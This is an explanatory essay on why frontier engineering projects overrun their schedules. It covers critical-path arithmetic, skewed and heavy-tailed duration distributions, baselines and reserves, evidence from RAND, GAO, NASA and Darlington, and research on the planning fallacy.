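# Schedule Overruns in Frontier Engineering Projects and the Problem of Unknown Unknowns

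## How a project schedule is built and what counts as an overrun

A schedule overrun is the time a project takes beyond the completion date its planners set. Overruns are common in engineering and are the usual outcome in frontier projects, which depend on a technology, or a scale or combination of technologies, that nobody has yet proven in use. Examples of these projects, also called first-of-a-kind projects, include a new type of reactor and a spacecraft that puts familiar parts into an unfamiliar arrangement. People generally agree that such projects run late but disagree about why, and the answer matters to anyone who has to decide how far to trust a planned completion date.

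Part of the lateness comes from the arithmetic planners use to turn a list of tasks into a finish date, and can be explained without psychology or politics.

### From a list of tasks to a date

Planners divide the work into tasks, estimate how long each will take and record which tasks depend on others. NASA's *Schedule Management Handbook* (2020) recommends estimating three durations for each task (minimum, most likely and maximum) and stating the reason for each. Scheduling software then works forward through the dependencies to find the earliest dates each task can start and finish, and backward from the end to find the latest dates that would not delay the project. The difference between a task's early and late dates is its float. The chain of tasks with the longest total duration is the critical path, and its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish.

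Suppose a satellite's body takes 12 months to build and its camera takes 9, and assembly and testing take another 4 months once both are ready. The critical path runs through the body, so the project takes 16 months. The camera has 3 months of float, so a 2-month delay to it does not delay the project. A 5-month delay to the camera moves the finish to 18 months, and the critical path then runs through the camera instead of the body. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns in its *Schedule Assessment Guide* against confusing "critical" with "important". A dull task such as training may be on the critical path while the engineering task that everyone worries about is not.

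The critical path method depends on a complete list of tasks. The software cannot account for a task that nobody listed, so if that task is on the true critical path, the calculated finish date will be too early. GAO thinks it unlikely that the planners of any major programme will identify every activity.

### Most likely, median and mean durations

The software adds up a single duration for each task along the path, so the total depends a good deal on which duration the planner enters. The most likely duration is the peak of the distribution. The median is the duration that the task will exceed half the time. The mean is the average over many repetitions, including the disasters. These three differ because early and late finishes are not symmetric. A one-month task can finish at most one month early but may finish a year late.

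*Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) gives the example of a task that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week and the mean is 1.17 weeks, so an estimate of one week is right as a median but too short as an average. Bernhardsson writes that "Means add, but medians do not," so the difference hardly matters for a single task but does matter when the estimates for several tasks are added together.

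A standard way to model such lopsided durations is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Its two parameters are the median *m* and the spread of the logarithm, sigma (σ). The other two measures follow from them:

- most likely duration = *m* × e^(−σ²)
- mean duration = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

With a median of one month and a sigma of 1, the most likely duration is 0.37 months and the mean is 1.65 months. About one task in six takes longer than 2.7 months, and one in a hundred takes longer than ten.

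If ten of these tasks are done one after another, their medians sum to 10 months and their means to about 16.5. A planner who promises 10 months has given each task an even chance of meeting its estimate, but if the tasks are independent, the project has only about a one-in-eight chance of finishing on time. This is because each quick task saves a few weeks, while one slow task can lose more than all the quick ones have saved. A planner who added up the most likely durations would do far worse, promising the project in under four months.

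Two sources give some support for a sigma of 1. In a set of software task records that Bernhardsson found online, the median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1 and the mean was 1.81. *Task estimation*, an essay on developers' forecasts, likewise fits a lognormal with a sigma of 1 whose median is the developer's own estimate. Both sources concern software tasks, which are very different from reactors and rockets, and Bernhardsson doubts that the records are representative even of software tasks. The 65% gap is therefore best taken as an illustration of the mechanism.

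The gap is much smaller for familiar work, because people who have done a task before know roughly how badly it can go. GAO's guide gives minimum, most likely and maximum durations for seven finishing tasks in a house, such as hanging drywall and laying tile. The most likely durations add up to 20 days, and the means add up to 21 under the usual assumption that each duration follows a triangular distribution set by those three values.

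The gap between a task's mean and median duration grows steeply with uncertainty, because sigma is squared in the formula. Bernhardsson gives the example of three tasks that each have a median of one week but have sigmas of 0.5, 1 and 2. Their means are 1.13, 1.65 and 7.39 weeks. The least understood task accounts for nearly three quarters of the expected total, though a plan that listed only medians would show all three as equally long. I expect most frontier projects to include at least one task like the third.

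### Work that runs in parallel

When tasks follow one another, an early finish can make up for a late one. But if parallel tasks must all finish before the next step, such as final assembly, can start, the latest one sets the start date, however early the others finish. If ten subsystems each have a 90% chance of being ready on time, and those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For assembly to have a 90% chance of starting on time, each subsystem would need about a 99% chance of being ready.

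A milestone that depends on several paths can be more likely to be late than any one of them, an effect schedulers call merge bias. In a Coast Guard cutter schedule that GAO examined, 57 activities converged on a delivery milestone that was already five days behind. Even if each of 57 independent paths had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance that all of them were on time would be only 56%.

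Both calculations assume that task durations are independent, but real tasks share staff, suppliers and assumptions, so their durations tend to be positively correlated, running long or short together. This correlation makes parallel subsystems more likely to all be ready on time. With perfect correlation, the chance that all ten are ready would be 90% instead of 35%, and real projects fall somewhere between. NASA suggests a default correlation of 0.3.

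When tasks follow one another, correlation between their durations widens the range of possible totals without changing the mean. If the ten one-month tasks were perfectly correlated, their total would still average 16.5 months, and the chance of finishing within 10 months would rise from one in eight to one in two. But the duration that one project in twenty exceeds would also rise, from about 29 months with independent tasks to about 52. Frontier projects are especially prone to misjudging a technology, which is GAO's example of a shared cause. If the technology is less mature than the engineers assumed, design, fabrication and testing all run long together.

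### Contingency, the baseline and what counts as late

Planners who know all this add contingency, also called reserve: time that they hold for problems and assign to no task. To decide how much, analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random duration for every task, recalculates the finish date and repeats the process thousands of times. They then pick a level of confidence. The contingency is the gap between the date in the plan and the date by which, say, 80% of the simulated projects have finished. (NASA calls this reserve "margin" and keeps "contingency" for weekends and holidays that a late project could work through.)

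In GAO's house example, adding up the task durations along the critical path gives a finish date of 10 February. In the simulation, the chance of finishing by then is only 7%, and a builder who wanted 70% certainty would have to promise 2 March. When GAO's analysts instead modelled a list of specific risks, such as an incomplete design, the 70% date moved to 14 April. The amount of contingency therefore depends heavily on what the analysts think to include in the model.

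Simulations can also predict completion dates that are too late. For a veterans' hospital in Las Vegas, GAO's simulation showed a 50% chance of completion by 1 March 2012. The Department of Veterans Affairs accepted the building on 14 December 2011, over three months after its own deadline but earlier than at least 90% of the simulated completion dates.

The date and cost that managers finally approve form the baseline, against which they and their auditors measure later performance. The slippage factor is the actual time divided by the time first estimated, so 1.5 means the project took 50% longer than first estimated. The cost-growth ratio, by contrast, is the estimated cost divided by the actual cost, so 0.5 means the project cost twice its estimate. Schedule and cost overruns need not rise together, so a figure for one is weak evidence about the other.

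Whether a project has overrun depends on which baseline is used. NASA's *PP&C Glossary* defines the baseline schedule as the original approved plan "plus or minus approved scope changes", so delay caused by work the customer adds later may not count as an overrun. GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of the agency's major projects, explains that NASA also keeps two sets of commitments. The project manager works to a management agreement, while the agency answers to Congress for a looser baseline that may include further reserve held at headquarters. A manager can therefore miss the internal date without the agency missing the date it committed to Congress.

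NASA sets a project's baseline only after preliminary design, at the review that approves the project for final design and construction. Of the 36 major projects in GAO's review, 17 had not reached that point, so any delays against earlier expectations did not count as overruns. If development cost later grows by 30% or more, NASA replaces the baseline, which it calls a "rebaseline". A delay of six months or more to a major milestone triggers a "replan", which keeps the existing baseline.

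The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured against. If planners expect a project to take 60 months, managers rebaseline it at 84 and it finishes in 90, its slippage factor is 1.5 against the first estimate and 1.07 against the second. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) continues to measure restructured military programmes against their original estimates, which is the better practice for judging how good those estimates were.

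### Problems on the list and problems off it

Contingency works best for known risks, which are problems that planners have listed and can give a rough probability. The standard example is a failed test. After a failure, engineers have to find the cause, plan and carry out a repair, and test again, but planners often schedule the test as though the product will pass. An analyst can add the extra steps to the simulation, with a probability that they will be needed. The managers of the Coast Guard cutter programme had identified only one risk, "test or installation phase failure", when 3,920 activities remained.

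An unknown unknown is a problem that is in neither the plan nor the risk list because nobody on the project has thought of it. Some are knowable unknowns, which a deliberate search could have found beforehand. For example, the executive of the Las Vegas hospital project had identified 22 risks, and GAO found 11 more by interviewing 14 people who knew the project.

Someone had thought of those 11, but not the person keeping the list. Browning argues in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* that this is typical, because investigations of disasters and overruns commonly find that somebody on the project knew the crucial fact but it never reached the people in charge. Browning suggests that perhaps most so-called unknown unknowns were knowable in this way. A reader of the essay objected that almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened. Browning replied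 that in many cases people did know at the time. That is a good answer for those cases, but it leaves open how many others there are.

Browning notes that other problems arise from unforeseen interactions among parts that engineers understand well separately. For example, a new reactor might combine a coolant and a seal that have each served for decades in different machines, and after a year at high temperature the seal might begin to crack. No record of the reaction would exist, and a short test would not reveal it. The reaction would be an unknown unknown in the full sense, and no simulation would include the delay it causes as a task or a listed risk. Analysts can only widen the ranges on the tasks they do have, which NASA advises because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

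### How unproven a technology is

Engineers grade the maturity of a technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, which runs from 1 to 9. GAO's assessment of weapon programmes sets out the version that the US Department of Defense uses:

| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principles |
| 2 | A concept for a practical use, still speculative |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical functions, by analysis and laboratory work |
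| 4 | Basic components working together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components working with realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment |
| 6 | A representative prototype working in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype near the planned system working in real operating conditions, such as in an aircraft or in space |
| 8 | The finished system passing its tests in its final form |
| 9 | The finished system succeeding in actual missions |

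Projects often start low on this scale even when they need to move quickly. GAO found that between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes still had immature technologies when they entered a US military track meant to finish within five years. A project that combines several level 9 technologies in an arrangement nobody has tried, as with the coolant and the seal, is still a frontier project, but the scale does not show this because it grades each technology separately.

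A planner who understands skewed durations and merging paths can allow for both, so they alone do not explain why frontier projects keep running late. One explanation is that planners sincerely expect their own project to go better than similar ones did, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. Another is that people who want approval gain by quoting early dates, and sponsors tend to pick proposals whose estimates are too low. The remaining explanation is hidden work, the tasks that new technology requires but nobody can list until the project is under way. Even an honest and careful planner will leave these out.

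## How late frontier projects have run

Frontier projects usually run late by a large fraction of the planned time. The size of the overrun varies widely and tends to grow with the novelty of the technology. However, researchers have measured cost overruns more thoroughly than schedule overruns.

### Twenty-two weapon systems

Marshall and Meckling worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Their paper *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962) compared early and late estimates for 22 American military aircraft and missiles. For each system, they divided the latest available estimate of the average production cost per unit by the earliest, so a factor of 4 means that the estimated unit cost had quadrupled.

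The factors averaged 6.5, or 4.1 without one missile whose cost rose nearly 58-fold. Some of this growth was not really estimating error. Prices had risen by 28% on average between the two estimates. More importantly, the services usually bought fewer units than planned, partly because costs had risen, and short production runs cost more per unit. Two analysts corrected for both effects separately and arrived at averages of 3.2 and 2.4, so a good deal depended on their judgement. (Marshall and Meckling describe the result as an increase of 240 to 300 per cent, but factors of 2.4 and 3.2 are increases of 140 and 220 per cent.)

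Technical experts then graded each system by the size of the technical advance it sought. The corrected cost factors rise with the grade:

| Technical advance | Systems | Mean factor, first analyst | Mean factor, second analyst | Range across both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 to 14.7 |

When the experts graded the systems, they may already have known which had gone badly. But the pattern also appears when the systems are sorted by type, which hindsight can't affect. Cargo and tanker aircraft, which mostly used engines and other parts already in service, had a mean factor of 1.2. Missiles, which needed new guidance and propulsion, had a mean of 6.4 or 4.1.

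Four of the ten most ambitious systems showed almost no cost growth. For three of them, the earliest estimate the researchers could find dated from fairly late in development, when engineers already knew much of what they were building. Leaving those three out raises the mean for large advances to 6.7 or 4.4. An overrun can look small only because the first estimate came late, and the same problem affects NASA's figures today.

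Marshall and Meckling had usable schedule data on only ten of the 22 systems. The ratios of actual to planned development time were 2.5, 2.0, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1, an average of 1.5. Delays ranged from about four months to five years and averaged two years. The worst system was planned to take a little over three years and took more than eight. None of the ten had its funding cut below the planned level, so budget cuts do not explain the delays.

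Biased planning could explain why all ten systems were late, but bad arithmetic could produce much the same result. A planner who adds up the medians of ten uncertain tasks, as in the earlier example with a sigma of 1, will finish late seven times in eight and take, on average, 1.65 times as long as promised. The chance that ten such projects all finish late is about one in four. The arithmetic doesn't explain why planners kept quoting such dates after seeing the results.

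Marshall and Meckling warned that their cost records were "particularly messy". The earliest estimates came from different stages of development, and some of the latest figures were still estimates because the programme was unfinished or cancelled. It was not always clear which subsystems or spare parts an estimator had included. Dates were ambiguous too, since a unit could receive new equipment long before it could use it. Where they had a choice, they picked dates that made the delays look small, and they thought their cost factors were also more likely to be too low than too high. They doubted that the figures would apply exactly outside military work.

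A deeper difficulty is that the finished product is seldom the one the estimators costed. A program might plan for 15 test articles and end up needing 45. Estimators can always reply that the original design would have cost what they estimated, and nobody can check, because nobody built it. Marshall and Meckling answered that officials had used the estimates as the price of a certain performance by a certain date, so it was fair to test them on that basis. This is a good standard for judging whether an estimate was useful, but it counts every improvement the customer later asked for as a forecasting error.

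The systems came close to their promised performance, although most fell slightly short in some respect, often reliability. When a technical problem forced a choice, the military usually accepted a higher cost or a later date rather than a weaker weapon.

### Does novelty delay projects as well as raising their cost?

Marshall and Meckling wrote that schedule estimates, like cost estimates, were more accurate for less ambitious projects, but they published a breakdown only for cost. Better evidence on time comes from the drug industry. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a review of overrun studies, reports data that a team led by the economist Edwin Mansfield collected from two American pharmaceutical companies. At one company, projects to put an existing drug into a new form ran 33% over their planned time, and projects to develop a new chemical entity ran 89% over. At the other,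 improvements to existing products ran 164% over, and new products ran 224% over.

Novelty made projects later within each company, but the difference between the companies was larger than the effect of novelty. Relative to plan, the second company's improvements took longer than the first company's entirely new drugs. Those improvements cost only 41% more than planned, so a project's cost overrun can be a very poor guide to its delay.

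The average delay RAND found was not unusual for development work. The review also lists a survey in which 91 projects at 54 Swedish engineering companies ran 60% over schedule and 80% over budget. RAND researchers later found a similar link between new technology and cost growth in pioneer chemical plants.

### Weapon programmes in 2026

In its July 2026 review, GAO put the average time from the start of a major American weapons programme to its first usable capability at just over 12 years. That figure seems to be a forecast for programmes still under way. The 43 programmes that had already delivered took an average of 132 months (11 years), while 17 that had yet to deliver were expected to take 149 months (12.4 years). The average across both groups is about 11.4 years.

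The average also measures duration, not lateness, so a programme that was planned to take 12 years and did so would count towards it without having overrun.

GAO expects the average to rise. The current figure excludes six programmes that have no current delivery date, most of which are setting new baselines after long delays. Official dates can also be slow to reflect delays. Of the programmes GAO examined closely, only two postponed their first capability by more than a year, down from six the year before. But eight others postponed earlier steps on which that capability depends, such as operational testing or the decision to start full production. The Columbia class submarine is officially six months late in reaching first capability, but the Navy estimates that the lead ship will arrive at least 18 months after its contracted delivery date. Programmes cited software faults, poor test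 results and immature technology among the reasons for delays.

Cancelled programmes have no delivery time, so averages can leave out the worst failures. In late 2025 the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* points out that this problem is worse for development than for construction, because firms often abandon development projects but seldom leave a bridge half built.

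Deciding when a programme has delivered can be difficult. The Air Force's KC-46A tanker officially reached its first capability in October 2024, but as of GAO's 2026 review it had still not met a separate milestone for having the required assets available.

### NASA's better year

NASA's recent delays have been much smaller. GAO found that only two of NASA's 18 major projects in development slipped in the past year, each by one month. One, an experimental aircraft designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, needed extra software updates and taxi tests. The other, a radar satellite built with India called NISAR, had to wait while the Indian space agency investigated a launch failure on another mission. A third project, the space probe IMAP, launched three months early, which shortened the combined schedule of the 18 projects by a month overall.

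Yet their cumulative delay rose from 13.1 years to 14. GAO calculates this figure by adding up how late each current project is against its original baseline and subtracting the time by which any are early. Two projects that were a combined 12 months ahead of schedule had left the portfolio since the previous review. Their departure added 12 months to the total, while the remaining projects reduced it by one month.

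The same arithmetic will lower NASA's total delay next year. The Orion crew capsule, the quiet supersonic aircraft and NISAR have all flown and will leave the portfolio. They account for about 9.5 of the 14 years of delay, so the total will fall by about two thirds even if no project makes up lost time.

A single year is also short compared with the life of a project. If every project had a one-in-nine chance of slipping each year, about half would slip at least once in six years. The four projects NASA completed during GAO's review give a better idea of how late projects end up. IMAP was three months early, and the other three were 2.8, 3.0 and 3.8 years late.

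Much of that lateness disappears if one measures from the newer baselines that NASA adopted along the way. GAO lists four projects with replacement baselines:

| Project | Original baseline | Replacement baseline | Actual or expected date | Years late against original | Years late against replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion crew capsule | April 2023 | May 2024 | April 2026 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
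| Quiet supersonic aircraft | January 2022 | October 2024 | October 2025 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| NISAR radar satellite | September 2022 | October 2024 | July 2025 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Solar electric propulsion | December 2024 | October 2028 | January 2029 | 4.1 | 0.3 |

GAO's total puts the four projects nearly 14 years behind their original baselines combined. They are about four years behind their revised baselines.

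The total leaves out other delays, including any from before NASA set a baseline. NASA never set a baseline for one major programme, in which it hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, with key milestones due in 2017. SpaceX reached its milestone in November 2020, more than three years late. As of GAO's July review, Boeing was expected to reach its milestone in autumn 2026, nine years late. Adding Boeing's delay would raise the total from 14 years to 23. The two companies were doing much the same job for the same customer, so the gap between them also shows how widely delays on frontier projects can vary.

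Schedule reserves absorb some delays before they affect a project's baseline date. NASA's lunar lander project was more than a year behind on two important demonstrations but reported no delay because it had not yet passed its baseline date. An upgrade to NASA's large Moon rocket used one month of its reserve to cover a delay and had one month left. A reported delay of zero may therefore mean only that a project has not used up its reserve. Of the ten projects that reported no change from the year before, NASA had cancelled one, stopped or paused work on two, and was still reviewing the schedules of two others.

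The good year shows that most NASA projects can go 12 months without delaying their planned dates once they have a preliminary design and a reserve. It is weak evidence about how accurate the dates were when the projects were first proposed.

### Frontier projects that finished early

Some frontier projects finish early, even against their original baselines. Boyle (2026) reported in *Roman Rises! Five Things to Know About NASA's New Space Telescope* that the Roman telescope launched on 30 August 2026. That was before both NASA's original commitment date of October 2026 and its later one of May 2027. Roman carries an experimental coronagraph, which blocks a star's light so that astronomers can see planets near it.

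GAO included 0.6 years for Roman in its 14-year total because it used the May 2027 date, but that delay never happened. The telescope did exceed its original cost baseline of $3.9 billion. *Roman Space Telescope launches into space on NASA quest* (Dunn, 2026) gave the price as $4.3 billion.

Roman and IMAP show that new technology does not always make a project late. But the dates they beat were easier to beat than the early estimates that Marshall and Meckling used, because NASA set those dates after preliminary design and included schedule reserve.

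### Two projects at Darlington

The Darlington nuclear site in Ontario allows an unusually close comparison between new and familiar technology. Its owner, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), is building the first of four small modular reactors there, which are designed to be smaller and quicker to build than conventional reactors. The province approved construction in May 2025, with the first reactor due to start commercial operation in October 2030 at a cost of C$7.7 billion, including systems that all four would share.

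OPG dropped both targets eighteen months later, according to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026). OPG gave no new date and expects to largely finish a reassessment by mid-2027, so nobody can yet calculate the project's slippage factor.

OPG said that the supplier, GE Vernova Hitachi, was still engineering its first-of-a-kind design, and that this was affecting construction and the supply chain. The supplier agreed that the design's maturity mattered but also cited procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risk. Both companies have an interest in who is blamed, but neither denied that the design was unfinished, and inflation explains the higher cost better than it explains the missed date.

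GE Vernova Hitachi based the new reactor on a larger design that American regulators had already certified, and the reactor uses an existing licensed fuel. Even so, OPG started building it before the engineering was complete.

At the same site, OPG was refurbishing four existing reactors. It had planned to return the first to service in early 2020 and the last in 2026. The last restarted in March 2026, over four months ahead of schedule according to OPG (2026). OPG later reported that the work had cost less than its C$12.8 billion budget.

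The refurbishment was also a very large nuclear project, with the same owner and on the same site, so size, nuclear work and OPG's management cannot by themselves explain the new reactor's delay. Novelty is the obvious difference between the two projects, but not the only one. The refurbishment crews did similar work on four reactors and could learn from each, and OPG had planned the job carefully. Comparing only two projects cannot show how much each of these differences mattered.

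### How extreme the worst overruns are

An average slippage factor of 1.5 is a poor guide if the distribution of overruns is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average. Testing for a heavy tail requires data on at least hundreds of projects, far more than anyone has for frontier engineering, so the best evidence comes from ordinary information technology projects.

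For *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected records of 5,392 IT projects from companies and US government agencies. They could compare actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median project came in at its estimated cost, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. In the most extreme case, a software job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

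They concluded that the large overruns follow a power law. Under a power law, the chance that an overrun exceeds *x* is

P(X > x) = (x₀ / x)^k, for x above x₀

where *x₀* is the point at which the tail begins and *k* is the tail exponent. Doubling *x* always cuts the chance by the same factor, however large *x* already is. A smaller *k* means a heavier tail. (Flyvbjerg and colleagues report α, which is *k* + 1.)

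They fitted the curve by maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. A power law usually describes only the upper part of a distribution, so they tried many starting points and kept the one at which the curve lay closest to the data. That starting point was a cost of twice the estimate, which 495 projects exceeded, and the exponent *k* was 1.3. They then refitted the curve to 5,000 random resamples of the data. The exponent barely changed, but the starting point varied a good deal.

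Two tests of whether the data could plausibly have come from a power law gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.27, so neither rejected it. The same tests rejected a lognormal distribution, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. The power law also fit better in a direct comparison across all the projects that exceeded their estimates.

With *k* at 1.3, the distribution has a finite mean but infinite variance. The average of past projects is therefore unstable, because one new disaster can shift it.

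### The case for a lognormal

The lognormal has a natural justification that the power law lacks. If each problem stretches a project by some percentage, the total overrun is a product of many factors, so its logarithm is a sum. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, which makes the overrun roughly lognormal. A lognormal also covers all outcomes, including early finishes, while the fitted power law covers only about a tenth of the IT projects. An earlier researcher, Little, found that a lognormal fitted the *schedules* of 106 software projects at one company, which on average took twice as long as estimated.

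Neither a power law nor a lognormal fits the IT cost data perfectly. A true power law has the same exponent, *k*, wherever one starts measuring. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that *k* was 2.2 when they started at the original estimate, 1.3 when they started at twice the estimate, and below 1 at some starting points between 7 and 19 times the estimate. The tail therefore gets heavier further out. A lognormal's tail gets thinner, so this pattern counts against the lognormal even more than against the power law. Mixing different kinds of project could produce the pattern, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in the tails by project size, type, duration or data source.

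They suggest that heavy tails arise because parts of a system depend on each other, so a problem in one spreads to the rest. In their simulation of a system with 300 components, one component overruns and passes the same overrun to every component linked to it. The results were consistent with a power law. But they had given two components 75 and 25 links and let the first overrun reach 280 cost units, the largest ratio in their real data. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism can produce extreme overruns, but not that it caused the ones they observed.

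The evidence for a very heavy tail is much weaker for schedule overruns than for cost overruns. In schedule data on 962 projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a tail exponent of 2.3, which gives a finite variance. On these fits, about one in eight projects that reach twice their estimated cost will go on to reach ten times the estimate, compared with about one in forty for time. One possible reason is that managers can often spend extra money to save time, a trade-off that Marshall and Meckling described.

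Both figures exclude cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the figures therefore understate the overruns. This is plausible, since firms with embarrassing records have less reason to share them.

### What a long delay predicts

A heavy tail changes how one should read a delay that has already happened. Suppose that delays follow a Pareto distribution, the standard power-law curve, with tail exponent *k*. If a delay has reached *t*, the chance that it will exceed some longer time *x* is (t/x)^k. Adding up these chances over all times beyond *t* gives the expected further delay, t/(k − 1). The expected final delay is therefore

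t + t/(k − 1) = kt/(k − 1)

With an exponent of 2, a project that is already *t* late has an expected final delay of 2*t*, so the expected remaining delay grows as the project gets later. For a project that is six months late, the expected final delay is a year, and for one that is two years late, it is four years.

The average delay is 2*t*, but most projects finish sooner. Half finish before the delay reaches 1.41*t*, and rare, very long delays pull the average up.

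The table compares this with two other distributions that both have a mean delay of 1.65 months. One is exponential, in which the expected further delay never changes. The other is the lognormal from the earlier examples, with a median of one month and a sigma of 1.

| Delay so far | Expected final delay, exponential | Expected final delay, lognormal | Expected final delay, Pareto with exponent 2 |
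|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 months | 4.2 months | 4 months |
| 5 months | 6.6 months | 8.3 months | 10 months |
| 10 months | 11.6 months | 14.9 months | 20 months |

The lognormal and Pareto distributions give similar estimates for moderate delays but increasingly different ones for long delays. The dispute over which is correct therefore matters little to a manager whose project is a few months late, but more to someone setting aside money or time for the worst case in a large portfolio.

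These forecasts assume that nothing is known about the project except how late it is. Engineers who have found the cause of a delay and tested the repair can make better forecasts. An exponent of 2 is only an illustration for frontier projects, because there are too few of them to estimate the real value. The largest slippage factor among RAND's ten systems was 2.5, but ten systems are too few to show how large the factor can get. The Sydney Opera House, whose roof needed building techniques that did not exist when work began, was due to take four years and took more than three times as long.

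## The case that planners are too optimistic

In 1969, when the Sydney Opera House was already six years late, the mayor of Montreal announced that the city's stadium for the 1976 Olympics would have the first retractable roof on any stadium. The roof was not in place until 1989. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) uses the episode to introduce the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when we know that similar projects ran late. But mayors have political reasons to quote early dates, and this one may not have believed his. Better evidence comes from people, many of them students, who had little to gain from a wrong forecast.

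### Forecasting from the case at hand

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished information about the particular case being forecast from information about similar cases. A publisher forecasting a novel's sales, for example, can consider its author, style and plot, or can look up how novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on the particular case, even when they know little about it, and give too little weight to the record of similar cases.

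A forecast based on a project's own details and steps is now called an inside view, and one based on the results of similar finished projects is called an outside view. The critical path method gives an inside view, however carefully planners apply it. Someone taking an outside view asks how long similar projects usually last, without trying to predict how this one might go wrong.

Inside-view completion dates tend to be too early because a project can go wrong in many ways. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a building that will be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. If a project faces 20 independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is only 36%.

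A detailed plan can hide how risky a job is. Few people would promise a date for a job that had a 60% chance of going to plan. But if they divide the same job into ten independent, equally risky steps, each step has about a 95% chance of going to plan, which is easy to treat as certain. The whole job is no safer than before, but anyone who checks the plan step by step will find nothing to object to.

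Planners who know they tend to be late often add an allowance. Kahneman and Tversky thought these allowances were rarely large enough, because people start from their original estimate and adjust it too little.

Kahneman and Tversky also argued that people neglect the record more when a project seems unique, and that being closely involved in a project makes it seem unique. Frontier projects are especially exposed to this, though their planners have a partial excuse, since Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have little or no relevant record behind them. But they thought that development projects in different technologies could still be compared by the percentage they overran.

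They said that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalised for it, but gave no figures. The experiments came later.

### When students expected to finish their theses

Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. They also asked for the dates if everything went as well or as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

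| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, 1.64 times the best estimates. That average leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

Lopsided durations could explain much of the gap between the best estimates and the results. If finishing times follow a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 0.5, a student who names the most likely date has only a 31% chance of meeting it, and the average time would be 1.45 times the forecast even if the forecast were not optimistic. The worst-case dates are much harder to explain this way, because half of the students missed them, and people should rarely miss a date that assumes everything goes wrong.

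The students' confidence also points to real optimism. In a second study, 104 students each described a piece of academic work and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. On average, they were 74% certain of finishing the academic work by the date they predicted, but only 37% of these pieces were done in time. For the other tasks, they were 70% certain, and 43% were done in time. Both kinds of task took over 1.8 times as long as predicted. Students who knew beforehand that the researchers would check their forecasts were just as optimistic, so a wish to impress the researchers is an unlikely explanation.

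The correlation between the students' predicted and actual thesis times was 0.77, so those who expected to take longer generally did. But most of them finished later than they had predicted.

### What people think about when they forecast

In a third study, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's remarks described plans for doing the work, 3% mentioned what might go wrong, and 7% concerned past projects, most of them successful. This is what one would expect of people taking an inside view. However, students who finished by their predicted dates were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past, and remarks about the past were too few to test whether thinking about it helps.

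The same students then explained why they had once finished a project later than expected, and why a friend had. On seven-point scales, assistants rated the causes students gave for their own delays as more temporary than those they gave for their friends' delays (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to the one project (4.2 against 3.6). Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who blames an unproductive weekend on visiting in-laws, and so expects to finish everything on a weekend when the in-laws are away.

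Engineers can make the same mistake without giving a single false explanation. The launch failure that held up NASA's NISAR satellite is unlikely to hold up the next one. But something else might, and a planner who sets aside each past delay as a special case will end up allowing for none of them. (The students chose which delays to describe, so they may have picked ones that really were exceptional.)

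A fourth study tested whether remembering past work makes forecasts more realistic. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

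| Group | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Finished in time | Average error, early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and linked it to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past barely changed the students' forecasts. When they linked it to the tutorial, the optimism disappeared, but individual forecasts were no more accurate because more students were now too pessimistic. This would help a manager with a hundred projects but not a manager with one, since the errors roughly cancel out only across many projects.

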